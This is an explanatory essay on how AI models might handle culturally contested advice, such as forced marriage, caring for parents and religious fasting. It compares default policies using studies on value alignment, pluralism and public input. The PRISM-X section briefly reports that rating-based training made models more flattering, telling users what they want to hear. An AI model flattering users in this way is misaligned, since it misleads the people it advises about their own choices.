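When a family is pressing a woman into marriage, the case for siding with her is very strong. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights requires the free and full consent of both spouses, so this isn't just a Western preference. The arguments for tradition give little reason to side against her. Her elders' knowledge might be a reason to meet the man they suggest, but not to marry him against her will. Cohen's argument doesn't justify preserving injustice, and parents who force her have failed in their own role. Many traditions also reject forced marriage. Catholic canon law, for example, treats a marriage entered under force or grave fear as invalid.

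That justifies a firm default in favor of consent, but not one against arranged marriage. If she likes the man and only wishes her mother would stop asking about the wedding date, a lecture on independence would be irrelevant. Local knowledge matters even when the pressure is severe, because an open refusal could put her in danger.

A son choosing between a career and caring for his frail parents is free to go or stay, so no right settles the question. The argument that an adviser serves the person asking means that the son should make the decision, but it doesn't tell him how much his parents' needs should count. The argument from roles is much stronger here than in the first case, because caring for frail parents is a reasonable duty and not a form of domination. So a general lean toward either choice isn't justified.

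Equality also matters, though less obviously. If he leaves, his sister may have to give up her job to care for their parents. A model that praises his independence without mentioning who will look after them could be putting a man's independence ahead of a woman's.

Suppose a Muslim woman with diabetes asks whether she should fast during Ramadan. She accepts the authority of her religion and wants to know what it requires of her. An adviser who serves her has to answer that question. Telling her to do whatever feels right would replace her standard with a secular one, so an argument that seemed to favor the lean counts against it in this case.

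A good answer would tell her that Islam exempts people whose illness makes fasting harmful, explain the medical risk, and suggest that she speak to her doctor and, if she wishes, an imam. If she asked instead whether she still believes in fasting, she would be questioning the standard itself, so the model would have no reason to assume that her religion should settle the matter.

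## Other defaults and their costs

Developers could give models a different default. To compare five options, suppose the eldest daughter lives in Nigeria, where most people would want her to stay with her parents, and has told the model that her career matters most to her. She asks whether to take the job abroad.

| Policy | What the model might tell her | Tests on real models |
|---|---|---|
| Match her country's average | "Stay. Most families here expect the eldest to look after her parents." | Yes, with survey questions |
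| Match her own stated values | "You've said your career comes first, so take the job and arrange care from abroad." | Yes, with general conversations and rewritten answers |
| Present several traditions without a verdict | "Your religion makes this care a duty. A liberal would say the choice is yours. A utilitarian would ask who else could help." | Benchmarks and training methods exist |
| Ask before advising | "Who could look after your parents if you left? How much does your father's wish count for you?" | Only a survey of attitudes to related methods |
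| Keep a floor of rights, with latitude above it | "Nobody may force you to stay. Beyond that, either choice could be right." | Mostly proposals |

These policies can overlap. A floor of rights doesn't settle whether she should go, so a developer who adopts one still needs another policy for the questions it leaves open.

### Matching the national average

Advice that follows the national average serves people who share the majority's values and people who want their relatives to live by those values. It fails dissenters like this daughter, and it can also fail whole communities. Nigeria has tens of millions of both Muslims and Christians, and an average of their views may fit neither group.

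Training a model to match cultures can even erase the differences between them. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small open models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, including Nigeria, Jordan, China and the United States. They then had each model answer 31 questions as particular people, using details such as country, age, sex and education, and calculated two scores out of 100:

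- **Alignment:** how similar the model's answers are to the real person's.
- **Diversity:** how much the model's answers differ between people from different countries.

Training raised alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points but cut diversity in every model. Diversity started between 17.5 and 31.2 and ended below 11, compared with 37.9 among real respondents. Real respondents used an average of 3.6 different options per question, while the trained models used between 1.1 and 1.7.

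This trade-off arises partly because an alignment score rewards majority answers. Suppose 60 percent of people would tell the daughter to stay, and nothing in a person's description predicts their answer. A model that answers "stay" at random 60 percent of the time matches a person's answer 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that always answers "stay" matches 60 percent of people, so it scores higher even though it represents the population less accurately.

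That can't explain everything. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8 percent of respondents answered "trust somewhat", but nearly all the trained models always answered "do not trust very much". Zhang, Xu and Zhang suggest that the models defaulted to a cautious option close to most people's answers. But always answering "trust somewhat" would have scored higher, since most respondents chose it.

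A model that matched each country's average well would answer differently for Nigeria and New Zealand wherever their majorities differ. The trained models mostly didn't, so the experiment shows how one training method failed but doesn't show what successful matching would look like. The software also always picked each model's most probable answer, which hides any remaining variety.

In the same study, training on all 14 countries had mixed effects on alignment with the Nigerian group that the models matched worst. It lowered alignment from 51.5 to 37.6 for Qwen2.5 but raised it for three of the six models. Alignment fell for all six only when the researchers left the United States and Australia out of the training data, although the study reports that training hurt alignment with this group across all model families.

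### A compromise between countries

A developer with one default for everyone can't match every country's average, but it could look for a compromise. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, trained eight models to represent eight countries, including the United States, Iraq, China, Denmark and Thailand. Pairs of these models then negotiated over 457 contentious questions:

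1. Each side starts with a few guidelines that express its country's core values.
2. The software calculates how much weight each side should give each guideline, so that neither could do better by changing its own weights alone.
3. Each side proposes new guidelines. A proposal scores well if it stays close to that side's original position, comes close to the other side's position, and doesn't repeat an earlier proposal.
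4. The negotiation ends when no new proposal would raise either side's score.

This method averaged 83.9 percent on a measure called acceptance across seven pairs of countries, compared with 38.9 and 41.0 percent for two simpler methods. Ordinary debate between the American and Thai models drifted toward the American position, while negotiation ended roughly halfway between the two.

The acceptance figure is based on *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a text is according to a model. The researchers calculated the perplexity of each side's answer using the other side's model, and counted a shrinking difference between the two numbers as growing acceptance. If both answers were very improbable but equally so, the difference would be zero and acceptance would look perfect. The figure therefore doesn't show that Americans or Thais would accept the result.

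In one negotiation between the English-speaking and African-Islamic sides, both gave the most weight to respecting sovereignty and treated human rights as secondary. Models then trained on negotiated answers moved closer together and toward the traditional end of the WVS map. That shift might suit the majority on each side, but dissenters have no representative in the negotiation.

### Matching the user's own values

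A chatbot that follows the user's stated values helps this daughter, whose views differ from her neighbors'. Her parents may lose out because they aren't in the conversation. She could lose out too if her stated values reflect a passing mood or the chatbot's influence. Rahman and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot can briefly shift people toward personal values.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people prefer models adapted to them. They brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier for a project called PRISM. Each person talked to four versions of Meta's Llama without knowing which was which.

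| Version | Share of first choices after one reply | Rating compared with the ordinary model (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to that person's earlier ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings together | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
| Prompted with a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Adapting the model to each person gained only about 1.5 points over pooled training. Describing the person in the prompt did worse than doing nothing, largely because it led to shorter replies, which people liked less.

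Training on ratings also made the models more flattering, and people rated flattering replies higher. A model that learns the daughter's values from her ratings may therefore also learn to tell her what she wants to hear. Personal training had a small benefit, but matching values well could still have a larger one, because people's ratings also reflect length, detail and friendliness.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VISA*, tried to match values directly. They trained a small model to rewrite an existing answer to fit a requested profile of Schwartz's ten values, rewarding it for both fitting the profile and keeping the original meaning. The model scored 0.87 for keeping the meaning, compared with 0.84 for the best of the commercial models they prompted to do the same job. Training raised its similarity to the requested profile from 0.67 to 0.71. Gemini 3 Pro fitted the profiles slightly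 better, at 0.75 to 0.76, but its score for keeping the meaning fell as low as 0.49.

Preserving the meaning may be the wrong goal when rewriting advice. If the original answer is "take the job", a rewrite for a traditional user that keeps this meaning can change only the reasons, for example by adding that the salary would pay for a nurse, but that user might need the opposite recommendation.

### Several traditions without a verdict

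Presenting a range of views helps users who want to think a decision through, and people from minority traditions may find their own views included. It does little for someone who wants a recommendation. It could also harm someone in danger if the model presents forcing her to stay as one of several reasonable options.

Researchers call this approach *Overton pluralism*, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that an answer should cover the views people support without adding ones that nobody supports. Suppose people hold five distinct views on the daughter's choice, and a model presents three of them plus one that nobody holds. It has covered 60 percent of the real views, and 75 percent of the views it presents are real.

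Both figures depend on who made the list of five. If researchers asked only people in London, a model would get no credit for including a view common in Lagos, and might lose credit.

Two benchmarks, OvertonBench and PluralEval, base their lists of views on human evidence, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes presenting a range of views a training goal. But even a complete list can favor one view, for example if a model gives autonomy three warm sentences and filial duty a grudging clause.

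### Asking before advising

Asking questions helps most when the right advice depends on facts the user left out. For example, if the daughter has a brother next door who is glad to help, much of the conflict disappears.

Asking questions burdens users who are in a hurry, who find writing difficult, or who would rather not tell a company about their family. The choice of questions can also steer people. "What do you want from your life?" points the daughter toward the job, and "Who will look after your mother?" points her toward home. Her answers also reveal what she hopes to hear, which makes it easier for the model to flatter her.

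Kirk and colleagues asked participants how acceptable they found different ways of adapting a model to its user. Methods that rely on information or ratings that users deliberately provide averaged 74.2 out of 100, while methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits averaged 52.5. This suggests that people would rather answer questions than have a model guess, but the experiment didn't include a model that asks questions before giving advice, and people might like this less after several questions.

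### A floor of rights

A minimum set of basic rights helps people whose families or governments would override those rights, including dissenters whom a default based on average national opinion would not protect. It disadvantages people whose traditions reject some of those rights, especially if they had no say in choosing them.

Proposals differ on what the floor should contain. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, want models to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful, and would allow different trade-offs between values above that floor. *Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests anchoring models to values that recur across cultures, such as safety, relationships, agency and taking part in a moral community.

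The choice of floor matters to the daughter. If she lived where a woman needs her guardian's permission to travel, a model with a floor of lawfulness might not help her leave, while one with a floor of rights would support her. The broader list in *Positive Alignment* doesn't settle her original question either, because the conflict is between her agency and her relationships.

Commercial models already have some fixed limits. According to Beltoft and colleagues, those in Claude's current constitution concern dangers such as weapons of mass destruction, attacks on infrastructure and illegitimate seizures of power. They don't test a rights floor in family advice.

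### What users say they want

The PRISM project also had 1,500 people from 75 countries describe in their own words how an AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted the answers by value in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026). Truthfulness was the most common, at 49 percent, and no other value passed 23 percent. But people meant different things by truthfulness, including citing sources, following expert consensus, presenting all sides, and stating unpopular facts.

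Some answers relate to the five policies. Eighteen percent of people objected to an AI that is biased or tries to influence users, 12 percent wanted it to adapt to the user or situation, and 10 percent wanted varied viewpoints or sources. One person wanted answers that fit their religious views. These figures can't be used to rank the policies, because the answers averaged about 40 words and people may have left out other things they wanted.

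Only one person mentioned honoring elders, and two mentioned collaboration or collectivism. Users may still value tradition, since the question was about how an AI should behave, not how a daughter should treat her parents. The respondents were also English-speaking online workers, and few came from Africa, South America or much of Asia.

### Letting the public write the rules

Developers could also let the public choose the default. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an early attempt in which about 1,000 Americans gave input through Polis, an online deliberation platform. The researchers turned this input into a constitution and trained a model to follow it, but people outside the United States had no say.

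In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States, ranked possible replies to sensitive prompts. A model ranked the same replies according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and the people agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI then decided which changes to make in response to the disagreements, adopting some and rejecting or postponing others. It acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone and raises the possibility of offering several.

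Condensing public input can also remove minority views. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), participants in the same project wrote and rated criteria for good answers to 986 prompts. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Its criteria included avoiding moral or religious commentary, pointing out patriarchal power, and explaining the Islamic context. The condensed version kept criteria for a neutral tone, evidence for the advantages, and a mention of gender equality, but dropped the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the condensed criteria often reflect the dominant views among participants.

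Beltoft and colleagues propose a "living constitution" that would keep minority views in the document. It would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately open. A contested provision would have a main text and at least one minority text of equal standing. On the daughter's question, the main text might give the most weight to a grown child's own goals, and the minority text might treat care for frail parents as a duty. A model could then present both, or use the main text by default and the minority text where it suits the deployment.

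They tested the process only in a simulation, with 1,000 artificial citizens and a 50-seat committee, and trained no model. When developers held half the seats, the process reliably kept out harmful provisions until more than 55 percent of citizens were trying to get them in. When developers held a quarter of the seats and at least three-quarters of citizens were acting in bad faith, the constitution typically consisted almost entirely of harmful provisions. The protection therefore depends heavily on developers being honest.

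The simulation also gives every provision a fixed label, harmful or harmless, which honest committee members usually identify correctly. A real committee would have no such label to identify, because people disagree about whether it is harmful to tell a daughter she has a duty to stay.
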